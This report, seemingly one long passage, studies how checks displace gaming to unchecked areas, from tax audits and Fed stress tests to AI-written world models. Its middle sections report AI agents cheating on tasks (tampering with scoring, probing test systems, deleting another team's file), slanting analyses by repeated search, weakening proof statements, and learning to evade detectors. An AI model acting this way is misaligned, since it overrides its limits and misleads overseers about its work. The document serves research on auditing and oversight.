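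Interviews with people the police had arrested help explain why they stayed where they were. A prostitute said she worked only in places where she knew how to find help. Drug dealers said that selling on someone else's territory could get them killed. The offenders also did not know where the extra policing stopped or how long it would last, so they had reason to be careful on nearby blocks too.

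A firm in Ecuador faced none of these obstacles. It could move its misreporting to another line of the same form in a few minutes, and no rival firm was defending that line. It also knew which line the authority was asking about. In the first round of emails, the authority did not say how much revenue it had found, and firms admitted only 36 cents per dollar of the gap. But they added about 94 cents of costs for every dollar of revenue they admitted, presumably because the email had asked only about revenue. Uncertainty about how much the authority knew led firms to admit less revenue, but it did not stop them from adding costs.

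The fall in nearby crime does not show what checking alone would have done, because the police also arrested people, and prosecutors worked to keep repeat violent offenders in jail before trial. Someone in jail cannot move to the next street, but a firm that gets an email from the tax office can still file another return. The program also offered prostitutes social services and drug treatment, which made it easier for them to leave prostitution.

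Displacement in Jersey City took another form, as some prostitutes began to arrange meetings with clients in advance so that they could stay off the street. Weisburd and colleagues say such changes in method were not uncommon, and the observers would have missed them because they counted only what they could see from the street. An author's switch from one assumption to another also resembles a change of method more than a change of street. Weisburd and colleagues give no figure for how much prostitution continued this way, but they expect it was less than before.

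### What goes with a high ratio

| Case | What the auditor checked | Where the gaming could go | Displacement ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ecuador | Revenue | Costs | 0.96, or about 0.9 measured in tax |
| US card reporting | Card receipts | Expenses | Roughly 0.5 to 0.9 among the businesses most affected |
| Sarbanes-Oxley Act | Accounting estimates | Business decisions | Unknown, and studies disagree on the direction |
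| Indonesian audits | Accounts and roads | Jobs for relatives | Roughly a quarter |
| Indonesian meetings | Wages | Materials | Roughly 0.1 to 0.25, but very uncertain |
| Jersey City | Policed blocks | Nearby blocks | Below zero |
| Jersey City | Street prostitution | Meetings arranged in advance | Not measured |

The two tax cases have the highest ratios. In both, an extra dollar of reported costs exactly cancels an extra dollar of reported revenue, the taxpayer reports both figures, and the tax office cannot easily verify the costs. In the cases with lower ratios, the substitute was less valuable or more dangerous. A job for a cousin is worth less to an official than cash, and moving to an unfamiliar street corner might do a dealer more harm than good. Where the substitute was easy to verify, as with the price of gravel, officials did not use it.

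These features tend to occur together, so we cannot tell from a handful of cases which matters most. The ratios also cover different groups. Ecuador's 0.96 applies only to the firms that raised their reported revenue. The great majority never responded, so the check cost them nothing that they would need to recover. The Indonesian figures are averages over whole villages, including any where officials were honest from the start.

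A bank's risk model is more like a tax return than a street corner, because default rates and loss estimates feed a single capital figure, the same bank supplies both, and a supervisor may need years of data to disprove either. That suggests a fairly large share of the gaming would move. But a bank has to defend its loss estimate to a supervisor, whereas a firm filing a tax return can enter whatever consulting fees it needs to restore its old profit. The range of defensible estimates may be too narrow for the bank to recover everything. The bank does risk less by trying, since inventing a fee is fraud and choosing an optimistic estimate is not. Only the Sarbanes-Oxley studies deal with people who choose among permitted assumptions, and there the law made the assumptions riskier to distort, so even those studies do not show gaming move from one assumption to another.

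## Would an AI that writes its own world model do the same?

In the cases so far, the people and firms that wrote the models stood to gain from a flattering figure. An AI system that writes a world model may have nothing to gain, but errors can still shift to the assumptions that reviewers don't check. If a developer has an AI generate many models and keeps one that passes review, that model is likely to contain the kinds of error that reviewers don't check for. In experiments with AI data analysts, reviewers approved most of the slanted analyses that this sort of search produced. There is much less evidence on whether checking one kind of assumption shifts the slant to another.

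### Who would write the model, and who would review it

Dalrymple and colleagues describe several ways to produce a world model. Engineers can write one by hand when they know or control the surroundings, as they already do for aircraft controllers. People understand the assumptions of a handwritten model best, but this approach may not work for an AI system that deals directly with people, the economy or a fragile ecosystem. In those cases an AI would have to produce the model. For example, a language model could write it as a probabilistic program, which is code that includes chance events and calculates how likely each outcome is. The AI would do most of the work, and people could still read the result.

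The paper ranks ways of building a world model by how much safety each would provide if it succeeded. Level 0 has no explicit model, and level 1 uses a trained simulator that nobody can look inside. At level 2, people test an AI-made model by checking whether it gives enough weight to models that scientists have already written. At level 3, human experts audit the whole model. Level 4 requires a proof that the model is a sound simplification of the laws of physics, and level 5 uses no model and instead requires safety in every possible world. A program written by a language model could reach level 2, 3 or possibly 4, depending on how thoroughly people audit it.

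The level 2 test would miss any assumption that the scientists' own models share. If those models all treat two kinds of failure as unrelated, an AI-written model that does the same will pass. A full expert audit could catch the mistake. But developers would turn to an AI author mainly when the world is too complicated for experts to model by hand, and those models would also be the hardest for experts to audit.

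Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that AI systems could also help with the review by criticizing a proposed safety specification or finding cases where two candidate specifications give different results. A reviewer who can't judge a page of logic may still be able to judge whether a particular outcome is acceptable.

Some assumptions may not be in the model. In *What Today's "World Models" Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety* (2026), Jie Zou of the University of York points out that learned world models are good at prediction but often leave out operating assumptions, limits on uncertainty and safety constraints. For instance, engineers might validate a self-driving car for clear weather and record that condition in a separate document, where an auditor who examined only the world model would not find it.

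An error in a world model could also spread further than an error in a bank's risk model. A bank that misjudges its borrowers understates its own capital requirement, but several developers might train and certify their systems with the same world model. Stanford Law School's *World Models and the Validity of the Learned Environment* warns that a flaw in a reused model can affect every certification based on it.

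### Where the British program stands

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public funder of ambitious research, has run a program since 2024 that tries to put these ideas into practice. The program's official page, *Safeguarded AI*, lists £59 million in total funding. Dalrymple was its first director and is now a technical adviser. The original plan was to show that advanced AI could do useful work under mathematical safety guarantees, and so build support for requiring powerful AI to act only through a "gatekeeper" that verifies its output.

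The program has since become narrower. ARIA (2025) said it stopped a planned machine-learning phase because it expected general AI models to gain many of the necessary abilities without its help. Ammann, the program's new director, added in a May 2026 statement of its aims, *Safeguarded AI*, that timely international agreement on a gatekeeper has become less likely. The program now concentrates on software tools for proofs and on cybersecurity, where it is funding eight projects with £22 million. ARIA dropped a second round of funding for physical systems, but first-round projects continue. The program ends in 2027.

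A world model for software can be fairly small. In one of Dalrymple and colleagues' examples, an AI translates code from one programming language to another, and the world model contains only limits on the program's inputs and a description of what an attacker can do. Such a model has fewer assumptions to get wrong than a model of a power grid. But even a small model can leave out something important. Attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting physical properties of the hardware.

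Ammann expects that as AI takes over more of the proving, trust will rest increasingly on the specifications and assumptions, which people will still have to audit carefully. The program is therefore funding tools that show reviewers hidden assumptions, unusual cases and counterexamples, in the hope that a small human team can audit the work of a much larger group of AI agents. If the tools look only for particular kinds of assumption, gaming may move to the kinds they don't look for.

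### Two pumps and a thousand models

Suppose a chemical plant has two cooling pumps, each of which fails with probability 0.001 per use. Its safety specification allows both to fail together with a probability of at most 0.00001. If the world model treats the failures as independent, the probability that both fail is 0.001 × 0.001 = 0.000001. This is a tenth of the limit, so the verifier proves that the system is safe.

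Now suppose that 5% of each pump's failures come from a cause that stops both, such as a power cut. (The 5% is only for illustration.) The joint probability is then

0.05 × 0.001 + (0.95 × 0.001)² ≈ 0.00005

or five times the limit. An audit of the individual failure rates finds nothing wrong, because each pump really does fail once in 1,000 uses. To see the problem directly, the auditor would have to run both pumps together about 20,000 times for each joint failure. The system meets the specification only if shared causes account for less than about 0.9% of failures. The honest alternative is to give the pumps separate power supplies, or to buy pumps that are a little more than five times as reliable.

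An AI could write a faulty model by simple mistake, as with the self-driving car's sensors in fog. Mistakes alone don't cause displacement, but selection among models can. Suppose the developer has the AI generate one model after another and keeps the first that both the verifier and the auditor accept. The AI has no preference about the result. One candidate in ten puts the pumps' failure rate far too low, at 0.0001, one in ten wrongly treats the failures as independent, and the two mistakes are unrelated. A model with neither mistake shows that the system is unsafe, so the verifier rejects it. Either mistake is enough for a model to pass the verifier.

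Out of 1,000 candidates, 190 pass. Of these, 90 have only the wrong failure rate, 90 have only the independence mistake and 10 have both, so 53% of the models that pass contain the independence mistake. The auditor then starts comparing failure rates with test records and rejects every model that gets them wrong. Only the 90 models with just the independence mistake still pass. The check has raised the frequency of that mistake among accepted models from 53% to 100%, although the AI is writing the same models as before.

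Nobody in this example picked an assumption because it was flattering, so the example isn't gaming by the definition used here. But the effect on safety is the same, and an auditor looking for signs of bad intent would find none.

How much the check helps depends on how many candidates the developer can generate:

| Candidates allowed | Chance of a false proof, no check | Chance of a false proof, failure rates checked |
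|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19% | 9% |
| 10 | 88% | 61% |
| 50 | Over 99.9% | 99% |

With one attempt, the check prevents about half of the false proofs. With 50, it prevents almost none.

These figures assume that the candidates are independent. An AI may repeat its mistakes, so 50 candidates would offer fewer than 50 separate chances to get past the auditor. The selection also begins only if the developer responds to a rejection by treating a correct warning as a failed attempt at modeling, instead of keeping the world model and improving the pumps.

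### How an AI differs from a bank

Having an AI write the model would probably change the effort needed to distort an assumption, the chance of getting caught and the loss that follows.

Changing a model costs an AI much less than it costs a bank, which may need new staff, software and approval. *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (Miao, Pritchard and Zou, 2026) reports an experiment in which an AI agent tried 100 versions of a statistical analysis in about 15 minutes for $1.68. A world model of a chemical plant would cost more than that, but an AI could still switch assumptions for far less than a bank could, so more of the gaming should move to assumptions auditors do not check.

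Because each attempt takes little effort, an AI can also try thousands of combinations, whereas a team of bank modelers can compare only a few. That makes it easier to find a set of small distortions that each fall within the auditor's margin of error but together turn a fail into a pass.

Penalties are harder to apply to an AI than to a bank. A bank caught gaming its risk model may lose the capital relief it gained, and its managers may lose their jobs, but an AI has no capital or career to lose. A regulator can fine the developer, but the fine deters the AI only if the developer changes how it trains or uses the AI, and the developer may not know which of the world model's assumptions is wrong. Penalties during training can also make the problem harder to detect, because AIs trained against a detector have sometimes learned to avoid detection instead of giving up the penalized behavior.

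An AI may also know more about the checks than a bank does. Banks read the rules and learn over the years what their supervisors care about, while an AI may have read the same rules in training, along with papers on how auditors work. If the auditor uses software that the developer can also run, the developer can test every candidate model before submitting one, and each rejection shows something about what the auditor looks for.

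All this suggests that an AI author would produce more displacement than a bank facing the same checks. But the argument comes from the theory, which assumes that somebody benefits when the model passes.

### What reviewers miss in AI-written analyses

Statistical analysis is a useful stand-in for world modeling because it involves many of the same choices, such as which data to use and what to leave out. Miao and colleagues gave AI agents data on four disputed questions, including whether immigration reduces public support for the welfare state. In each agent's instructions, they included a short statement of belief on one side of the dispute and asked for a rigorous analysis, but not for a particular result. Each agent tried ten versions of the analysis in each of ten rounds, then chose one of the 100 to report.

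The agents tended to report findings that matched the beliefs they had been assigned. On immigration, the gap between agents assigned opposing beliefs was 72% as large as the gap between human researchers with opposing views who had analyzed the same data. A smaller gap remained even when the data were scrambled so that immigration had no connection with attitudes to welfare.

An AI reviewer found no major error in 137 of the 160 reports (86%) and did not reject one side significantly more often than the other. Miao and colleagues also showed each of 40 analyses to three people with PhD-level training in statistics. At least two of the three found no major error in 31 of the analyses. The human reviewers often disagreed with one another, so their approval is weak evidence that an analysis was sound, but it does show that a slanted analysis can usually get through this kind of review.

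The slant came from the search, since agents on the two sides had nearly identical results after the first round. The gap grew as they saw their results and decided what to try next, and it grew again when they chose which version to report. The two sides tended to use different measures of immigration, both defensible. Agents with pro-immigration instructions more often measured new arrivals, which tended to give a positive effect on support for welfare. Those on the other side more often counted the immigrants already living in a country, which tended to give a negative effect.

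Miao and colleagues also tried something close to a check on a single class of assumptions. They fixed in advance the quantity the agents had to estimate, so no agent could choose a definition that suited its side. The gap between the sides remained similar. The agents may have made up for the lost choice of definition through their other choices, which would be nearly complete displacement, or definitions may have contributed little to the gap to begin with. To find out which, a researcher would need to compare how heavily the agents relied on their other choices with and without the restriction.

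A broader audit did better in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (Bertran, Fogliato and Wu, 2026). The researchers ran almost 5,000 AI analyses of three datasets, with the quantity to be estimated fixed from the start. An AI auditor read the complete record of each run, including the code, and scored it on 13 aspects of method. It rejected 23% of the analyses by agents with neutral instructions and 57% of those by agents the researchers had openly encouraged to look for a supportive result.

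Before the audit rejected any analyses, agents that the researchers had pushed hardest to find support for a hypothesis supported it 34 to 66 percentage points more often, depending on the dataset, than agents told it was implausible. Removing the rejected analyses narrowed the difference but didn't eliminate it. This fits the earlier point that examining the whole model works better than examining one class, although Bertran and colleagues did not compare their audit with a narrower one.

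Even a long list of categories can leave a lot out. *ForkSCOPE* (2026), a paper on mapping the choices AI analysts make, reports that about a third of 1,120 items from such analyses did not fit a fixed set of categories. An auditor working through those categories would have had no check for the items that did not fit.

### What cheating rates can and can't tell us

The security startup Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public tracker of AI safety tests, on 1 December 2026. One of its tests directly measures how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios for each of 20 models. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports that the rates ranged from 0.8% of runs for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Google's newer Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs. In one case, an agent that was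 supposed to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was still using.

Such a wide range is evidence against treating AI authors as a single kind. If the lowest rates carry over to world modeling, some AI systems might rarely distort a world model on purpose. But the tracker gives only one rate for each system, not rates before and after a new check, so it can't show displacement. Its test also counts acts such as tampering with the scoring system, which are closer to fraud than to gaming, and an AI system that would never do that might still choose data from a calm period.

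The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) uses a similar standard. It counts a model as cheating if the model goes outside the task's scope or does something the rules explicitly prohibit, so choosing a permitted assumption would not count. AISI also treats its cheating rates as lower bounds, because the AI monitor that reads the records may miss some cases.

A low rate of cheating is less reassuring when a developer can try again. If 0.8% of runs involve cheating and the runs are independent, the chance that at least one of 100 runs involves cheating is about 55%. A developer who keeps the highest-scoring run may well keep one that involved cheating.

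*Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) comes closer to measuring displacement. Kouremetis gave 22 models 23 hacking exercises that required breaking into a system to find a hidden piece of text. When the instructions did not forbid any method, the models cheated or tried to in 33.0% of attempts, by searching the web for published solutions or by looking for the answer in the files and systems that ran the test. Kouremetis then listed the forbidden methods and warned that cheating would mean automatic failure. The rate fell to 8.5%, and cheating shifted from web searches toward probing the test's own systems.

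Most of the cheating stopped, so displacement was at most partial. If no model had probed the test's systems before the warning and every remaining case involved probing, the new probing would amount to 8.5 percentage points. Web searches fell by at least 24.5 points, which gives a displacement ratio of at most 0.35. The true ratio could be zero, because probing's share of the remaining cheating would also rise if web searches had fallen faster than probing. The warning also covered both methods, so neither was really unchecked. The warning increased cheating in four of the models.

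None of these experiments adds a check on one class of modeling assumption and then measures whether an AI author distorts the others more. Such a test would cost little compared with bank supervision. Researchers could ask an AI to model a system whose true risk they know, check the failure rates it assumes in only half of the trials, and compare its assumptions about dependence between failures in the two halves. They would need to allow a single attempt in some runs and repeated attempts in others, because selecting among repeated attempts could shift distortion to the unchecked assumptions even if the AI's habits never changed.

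### Correct proofs of weak statements

AI systems that write mathematical proofs and verified software face a similar difficulty. A proof checker can confirm that a proof establishes a formal statement, but not that the statement means what the user intended. Suppose a user wants a program that sorts a list of numbers, and an AI writes a specification that requires only that the output be in ascending order. A program that always returns an empty list satisfies it, because an empty list has no numbers out of order. The specification should also have required the output to contain the same numbers as the input.

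Similarly, an AI that translates a conjecture into formal language might add an assumption that makes the conjecture easy to prove. If it adds two assumptions that contradict each other, any conclusion follows, so the proof checker accepts the theorem even though it is worthless.

Examples like these show that gaming or error can enter through the statement being proved, but they don't show that a proof checker makes this more common. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 AI-written proofs contain a logical error and another 50 prove too weak a statement. A checker removes the first 50. Weak statements are then more visible because they make up all of the remaining errors instead of half, but there are still only 50 of them.

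Displacement begins if the AI is allowed to both retry the proof and change the statement it is trying to prove. Weaker statements are generally easier to prove, so an AI that revises the proof and the statement until the checker accepts them will tend to end up with a weaker statement than it started with. A developer can prevent this by having people approve the statement first and then barring the AI from changing it. The same precaution would work for the pumps if experts settled the world model before anyone knew whether the system would pass.

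### Why an AI author might be easier to audit

An auditor can ask more of an AI than would be reasonable to ask of a bank, such as a list of every assumption in its model with a reason for each. The list may be incomplete, since an AI that never considered a power cut won't report leaving it out. But software can also record every version the AI tries, including those it discards, whereas human researchers rarely keep such a record. Miao and colleagues point out that AI makes a slanted search easier both to carry out and to detect.

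The auditor can also run the AI again under different assumptions. In the pump example, the joint failure probability is a tenth of the limit if no failures have a shared cause, but slightly over the limit if 1% do. An auditor who varied that assumption would see that the safety proof depended on it. A world model could also give a range for that percentage instead of a single figure, though somebody would still have to set the range.

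Bertran and colleagues tested reruns on a study of whether soccer referees give more red cards to dark-skinned players. They gave AI analysts one human team's published method and let them fill in whatever it left unstated. The results clustered around the team's estimate, so the unstated choices made little difference. If the results had been widely scattered, the reruns would have helped identify which choices mattered.

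Miao and colleagues turn this idea into a number, the m-value. They have AI agents produce thousands of analyses that pass review, and the m-value is the share of these with a result at least as extreme as the reported one. A low m-value suggests that the author may have searched for an unusual result. For the immigration question, the comparison set cost about $100 to produce, and 13.5% of the analyses that human researchers had reported fell in its most extreme 5%.

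The m-value measures whether a model is unusual, not whether it is wrong, so it would miss mistakes that most models share. If nearly all the AI-written pump models ignored shared causes, a model that ignored them would look typical. Reruns have the same weakness when every run comes from an AI that tends to make the same mistake.

An AI may also have no stake in the result. Bertran and colleagues found that agents reached only slightly different conclusions when the instructions just described a hypothesis as plausible or implausible. This seems to conflict with Miao and colleagues' finding that a stated belief alone produced a large gap. The difference may arise because Miao and colleagues had each agent work through 100 versions and report one, and the gap was close to zero after the first round. The two experiments also used different AI models and wording, so this explanation is only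 a guess. If it is right, an AI that writes one model without seeing whether it passes may be fairly neutral.

The developer, however, does have a stake, and selection works even if only the person who picks the model cares about the result. Similarly, if a developer rewards an AI whenever its models pass review, training will favor whatever habits lead to a pass, including mistakes that reviewers don't notice. The record of discarded attempts is therefore useful to an auditor only if the developer has to hand it over. An auditor who learned that the developer had discarded ten pump models before submitting one that passed would know to ask how it differed from the others.

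## Does it help to keep the checks secret or random?

An auditor who cannot check every class of assumption can still keep the model's author from knowing which ones it will check. In theory, a few unpredictable checks can then be as effective as many, as long as the author is penalized if caught and gets only one try. They help much less if the author can submit one model after another. Secrecy also has drawbacks, and in September 2026 the US Federal Reserve ended most of the secrecy around its bank stress tests.

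### One check for three classes

The bank in the earlier pricing example could get a low capital requirement by gaming its default rates at a cost of 0.2, its loss sizes at 0.3 or its dependence assumption at 0.5. Reaching the same requirement honestly cost 0.6, and getting caught cost 2. Suppose the auditor has enough staff to check one class of assumption a year and always finds any gaming there. If the auditor announces that it will check default rates, the bank games loss sizes instead.

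Now suppose the auditor picks the class to check at random after the bank has submitted its model, with a 50% chance of picking default rates, 37.5% loss sizes and 12.5% dependence. The expected cost of gaming rises to 1.2, 1.05 and 0.75 respectively. All three are above 0.6, so the bank reports honestly, although the auditor does no more work than before.

With these lottery odds, a penalty of 0.8 for being caught is just large enough to make honesty as good a choice as any of the three kinds of gaming. With a smaller penalty, no lottery over a single yearly check can deter all three.

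An auditor that picks a class to check at random has to keep the draw secret until the bank has submitted its model. If the auditor announces the result before the bank writes the model, the bank faces an ordinary public check and games something else. The auditor can still publish the list of possible checks and their odds in advance.

An auditor could also keep a secret list, checking the same classes every time without saying which. Its advantage over a lottery with a published list is that it can deter gaming the auditor has never thought of. The bank in the example had a fourth way to game its model, at a cost of 0.55, that the auditor had missed. The bank could see from a published list that nobody checks this class. With a secret list, it has to guess, and it stays honest if it thinks there is even a 2.5% chance of a check. Uncertainty of this kind may also have kept crime down on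 the unpoliced blocks in Jersey City. But a secret list stops working once a former inspector, or a consultant who has seen enough audits, tells the banks what is on it, whereas a secret draw can't leak before the auditor makes it.

Economists have studied a similar use of uncertainty in pay. *Model Secrecy and Stress Tests* (Leitner and Williams, 2020) describes a result from Ederer, Holden and Meyer (2018), who give conditions under which an employer who knows less than the worker gains by choosing at random between two pay schemes. Suppose a worker can divide 40 hours between speed and accuracy, and earns $10 for each hour spent on whichever one the employer rewards. If the worker knows that the bonus is for speed, he will spend no time on accuracy. If the employer will toss a coin afterward to decide which to reward, 40 hours on speed will earn him either $400 or nothing, while an even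 split will earn him $200 for certain. A worker who dislikes risk will spend some time on both.

An author could hedge in the same way, by making small distortions in several classes. If the auditor's check detects even small distortions, this fails because a bank that distorts all three classes gets caught whichever one the auditor draws. If the check detects only large ones, spreading the distortion across classes may work, as it did in the earlier example with two half-sized distortions.

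Sometimes the auditor does better by announcing its checks. Leitner and Williams cite a 2006 paper by Lazear showing that this can happen when people don't respond much to penalties. Suppose a bank gains 0.2 from gaming each of three classes and loses 0.3 for each one where it gets caught. A one-in-three chance of a check means an expected loss of only 0.1 per class, so the bank games all three. A certain check on one announced class would at least stop the gaming there. But a bank that needs to reach a particular capital figure would try to make up the difference in the other two classes.

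### What secrecy costs

Leitner and Williams study stress tests, in which a supervisor estimates how much capital a bank would have left after a severe recession. The supervisor writes the model, so the bank can't choose the assumptions, but a bank that knows the model can choose its assets to suit it. As with the leverage ratio, gaming mostly changes the bank's portfolio.

In their theory, a bank chooses between a safe asset and a risky one. The bank knows how much the risky asset would be worth in a crisis, while the regulator has only a rough estimate from its model. The bank always prefers the risky asset, but society is better off with that choice only if the asset would keep enough of its value in a crisis. A bank with the safe asset always passes the test. A bank with the risky asset passes if the regulator's estimate is high enough. Otherwise, it has to give up the asset and is penalized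 for failing.

If the regulator reveals its estimate in advance, the bank buys the risky asset whenever the estimate is good enough to pass, even if it knows the estimate is wrong. Secrecy makes the bank more cautious. Suppose it would gain $7 million from the risky asset if it passed and lose $14 million if it failed. It would buy only assets with at least a two-in-three chance of passing. That rules out a bad asset with a 30% chance, but also a sound one with a 60% chance.

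The regulator can fix this by making the test easier. If a lower passing mark raises the sound asset's chance of passing to 70% and the bad one's to 40%, the bank buys the sound asset and still avoids the bad one. Leitner and Williams prove that a regulator who can set the passing mark freely always does better with complete secrecy than with complete disclosure.

Partial disclosure can be even better than secrecy. The regulator might say only whether its estimate is above or below a certain level. A bank that hears "below" expects to fail and holds back, while one that hears "above" takes too much risk. The restraint outweighs the extra risk when the bank is very keen on the risky asset, because secrecy alone would then require a test so hard that it often failed assets the regulator's own model rated as good. For a bank with less appetite for risk, secrecy and an easy test work best.

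Full disclosure can beat secrecy, though, if banks differ enough from one another and the regulator has to apply the same passing mark to all of them. A mark that is easy enough for one bank may be far too easy for another. Differences that large seem realistic for large American banks, since some mostly trade securities and others mostly lend. There is also some evidence that banks hold back when they are unsure of the rules. Leitner and Williams cite a 2016 study suggesting that uncertainty about mortgage regulation led banks to make fewer mortgage loans.

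### The Federal Reserve publishes its models

The Federal Reserve (Fed) used to describe its stress-test models only broadly. In 2019 it began to publish some equations and show how the models treat hypothetical loan portfolios, but it still withheld much of the detail. Daniel Tarullo, then a Fed governor, had explained why in 2016: "Full disclosure would permit firms to game the system."

A bank that does well in the Fed's stress test can hold less capital. The test projects each large bank's balance sheet a little over two years into an imaginary recession, with unemployment of at least 10%. According to the Levy Economics Institute's *Smoothing the Stress Test* (2026), the bank must then hold an extra buffer equal to the largest projected fall in its capital ratio plus a year of dividends, or 2.5% of its risk-weighted assets if that is more. For example, a bank with $1 trillion of risk-weighted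 assets, a projected fall of 3 percentage points and dividends worth 0.5 points needs a buffer of 3.5%, or $35 billion. If it rearranges its assets so that the model projects a fall of only 2.5 points, it needs $5 billion less. Once the buffer is down to 2.5%, a smaller projected fall doesn't reduce it further.

In December 2024 the Fed said it would revise its stress test. The same month, trade groups sued it for more transparency and a say in how it makes the rules, as 鲍 recounts in *美联储6比1投票通过压力测试改革*, a Chinese news report on the reform. In October 2025 the Fed proposed to publish its models and to invite comments every year on the scenarios and any material changes to the models. According to the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell (2025), the Fed would publish draft scenarios by 15 October and final ones by 15 February. A model change would count as material if it moved any bank's projected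 capital ratio by at least 0.2 percentage points, or the average by at least 0.1.

Banks argue that the test works like a law. SIFMA (2026), a securities industry group, wrote in a joint letter with other trade groups that the models and scenarios impose binding capital requirements. It argued that the Constitution's due process clause and the statute on how agencies make rules therefore require the Fed to disclose the models and scenarios and invite comments. Banks also complain that it's hard to plan for a test they can't see, and that even their best preparation can end in a costly failure. When the final rules came out, two banking associations added that public comment makes the test more accurate.

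The accuracy argument has some force, because outsiders can't correct an error in a model they can't read. But banks have the most reason to read it, and they benefit from correcting only the errors that raise their requirements. Fed governor Michael Barr (2025), who voted against the proposal, warned in *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability* of a "one-way ratchet", in which banks object to whatever is too strict and stay silent about whatever is too lenient.

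Barr also described how he expected banks to game the published models. They could move into assets that the Fed's model rates as safer than their own models do. They could make their balance sheets look safer for a short time, or buy temporary hedges (contracts that pay out when other investments lose money) that they could not realistically keep during a crisis. The draft scenarios might make this easier, since a bank would know months ahead which events it would be tested against.

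His warning about a "model monoculture" concerns the whole system. If passing depends on the Fed's model, banks have less reason to invest in their own, and fewer people will look for risks that the Fed has missed. Banks may also crowd into the same assets because those assets do well under the model. Leitner and Williams say the Fed's more limited disclosure of 2019 could also make banks' assets more similar.

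One of Barr's objections is about gaming in this report's strict sense. The Fed's new model of bank income would rely on the industry's own estimates of some revenues and expenses, such as fee income. Because the model helps set banks' capital requirements, banks would have a reason to make those estimates optimistic.

Barr's best-known figure is about $115 billion. He said the new models for loans, markets and operational losses would have projected that much more capital than the old ones in the 2024 or 2025 test. The difference comes from changes in the Fed's own assumptions, applied to the same banks, so it does not measure gaming. The Fed expected changes to its income model to offset much of it, but Barr doubted the offset would last. He also noted that the Fed, in its proposal, expected gaming to increase but did not estimate by how much.

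Bloomberg's *Fed's Barr Offers Alternative Reforms to Big-Bank Stress Test* (2025) reported that Barr would prefer to separate capital requirements from the test results. This would weaken both the incentive to game the test and the due process argument. If supervisors used the test only to decide where to look, it wouldn't impose a binding requirement, so the Fed would have a better case for keeping it secret.

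### The final rules

The Federal Reserve (2026) announced the final rules on 30 September 2026. The vote was 6 to 1, with Barr against, according to *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios* (Campbell, 2026). The rules largely follow the proposal. *Fed, bankaların stres testine yönelik değişiklikleri tamamladı*, a report by the Turkish news agency Anadolu Ajansı, gives the main terms. The Fed must invite comments every year on its scenarios and on material changes to its models. From 2028, it will base each bank's buffer on the average of its last two test results. It expects the changes as a whole to cut yearly swings in capital requirements by about half without changing their overall level much.

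Banks with large trading businesses will also face two market shocks a year instead of one, and the larger of a bank's two losses will count. This makes hedging against the test harder. Suppose a bank would lose $10 billion in a shock where interest rates fall and $6 billion in one where they rise. It can buy a hedge that pays $5 billion if rates fall but costs $2 billion if they rise. With only the first shock in the test, the hedge cuts the bank's loss from $10 billion to $5 billion. With both, its losses are $5 billion and $8 billion, so $8 billion counts. A smaller hedge could reduce that, but only to about $7.1 billion.

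The second shock works whether or not the bank knows about it in advance, so it replaces some of the protection that secrecy used to give. It doesn't help with risks that neither shock includes. FindKnowDo's *Fed Proposes Greater Transparency in Stress Testing Framework* reports that the Fed proposed to cut its market risk factors from more than 20,000 to about 2,300, keeping the most relevant. A bank that can read the shorter list can look for risks outside it.

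The Fed could still use a secret draw without hiding its models. For example, a temporary hedge works only if the bank knows when the Fed will measure its positions. If the Fed picked the date at random afterward, the bank would have to keep the hedge all year, which would make the hedge much closer to a real reduction in risk.

### What would show that banks are gaming the published models

A drop in projected losses would not be enough to show gaming. The Levy Economics Institute notes that the projected fall in banks' capital ratios had already shrunk from 2.8 percentage points in the 2024 test to 1.6 in 2026. It attributes this to higher projected revenue, helped by higher long-term interest rates, not to lower losses. Anyone looking only at the totals could easily mistake further shrinkage for gaming, or miss gaming if lower projected revenue offset its effect.

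It would be more useful for the Fed to keep a second model that it neither publishes nor uses to set capital. If projected losses fell in the published model but not in the private one, banks would probably be choosing assets to suit the published model. The Fed could start with the models it is replacing, since it had not fully disclosed them before 2025. Running both models on the same portfolios would also separate the effect of banks' behavior from the effect of the Fed's own model changes.

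Banks already at the 2.5% minimum would be a useful comparison group, because a better result wouldn't lower their buffers. If gaming is common, banks above the minimum should move into the assets that the published models favor faster than banks at the minimum do. The comparison is imperfect because banks at the minimum tend to have safer portfolios, and some may expect to rise above it later.

Other signs would match Barr's predictions more directly. Banks might increase their hedges just before the date on which the Fed measures positions and reduce them soon after. Their portfolios might become more alike, especially in assets that their own models rate as riskier than the Fed's model does. Their estimates of fee income might repeatedly exceed what they actually receive.

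The Fed has much of the data it would need. Large banks file detailed reports for the stress test, which the Federal Reserve (2026) renewed in May with revisions that take effect on 31 December. But the Fed's October 2025 proposal would also stop requiring the documents that explain these reports, which Federal Reserve (2025) staff estimated to average over 10,000 pages per bank. Without these documents, the Fed may find it harder to tell why a bank changed its positions.

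Any effect may take time to appear. In February 2026 the Fed decided to keep banks' existing buffers until 2027, so a better result in the 2026 test brought no immediate reward. FindKnowDo's *FRB Finalizes 2026 Bank Stress Tests* reports that Governor Lisa Cook accepted that publishing scenarios early could lead banks to adjust their balance sheets. The freeze limited that problem for one year. Barr (2026) dissented in *Statements on Stress Test Capital Buffer Extension and Final 2026 Stress Test* because he wanted buffers to reflect banks' current risks. The 2027 test is therefore the first in which a bank could gain much by tuning its portfolio to the published models.

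### A simulation of public and private audits

Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *A benchmark for strategic auditee gaming under continuous compliance monitoring*, used a simulation to compare an announced draw with a secret one. They had in mind AI systems and online platforms that must report regularly under European Union law. A company reports a percentage in each of 12 rounds, and the auditor compares it with the true value in four rounds drawn at random. The true value starts at 50%, and the company overstates it by five percentage points whenever it misreports.

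| What the company knows | When it misreports | Average rounds before it is caught | Misreporting in unaudited rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which four rounds the auditor drew | In the other eight | Never caught | 400 |
| Nothing about the draw | Always | 1.3 | 400 |
| Nothing, but it guesses four rounds | In all but the guessed rounds | 2.1 | 257 |

The last column shows the size of the error times the number of people the report covers, summed over the rounds. For example, an error of 0.05 about 1,000 people in each of eight rounds gives 400.

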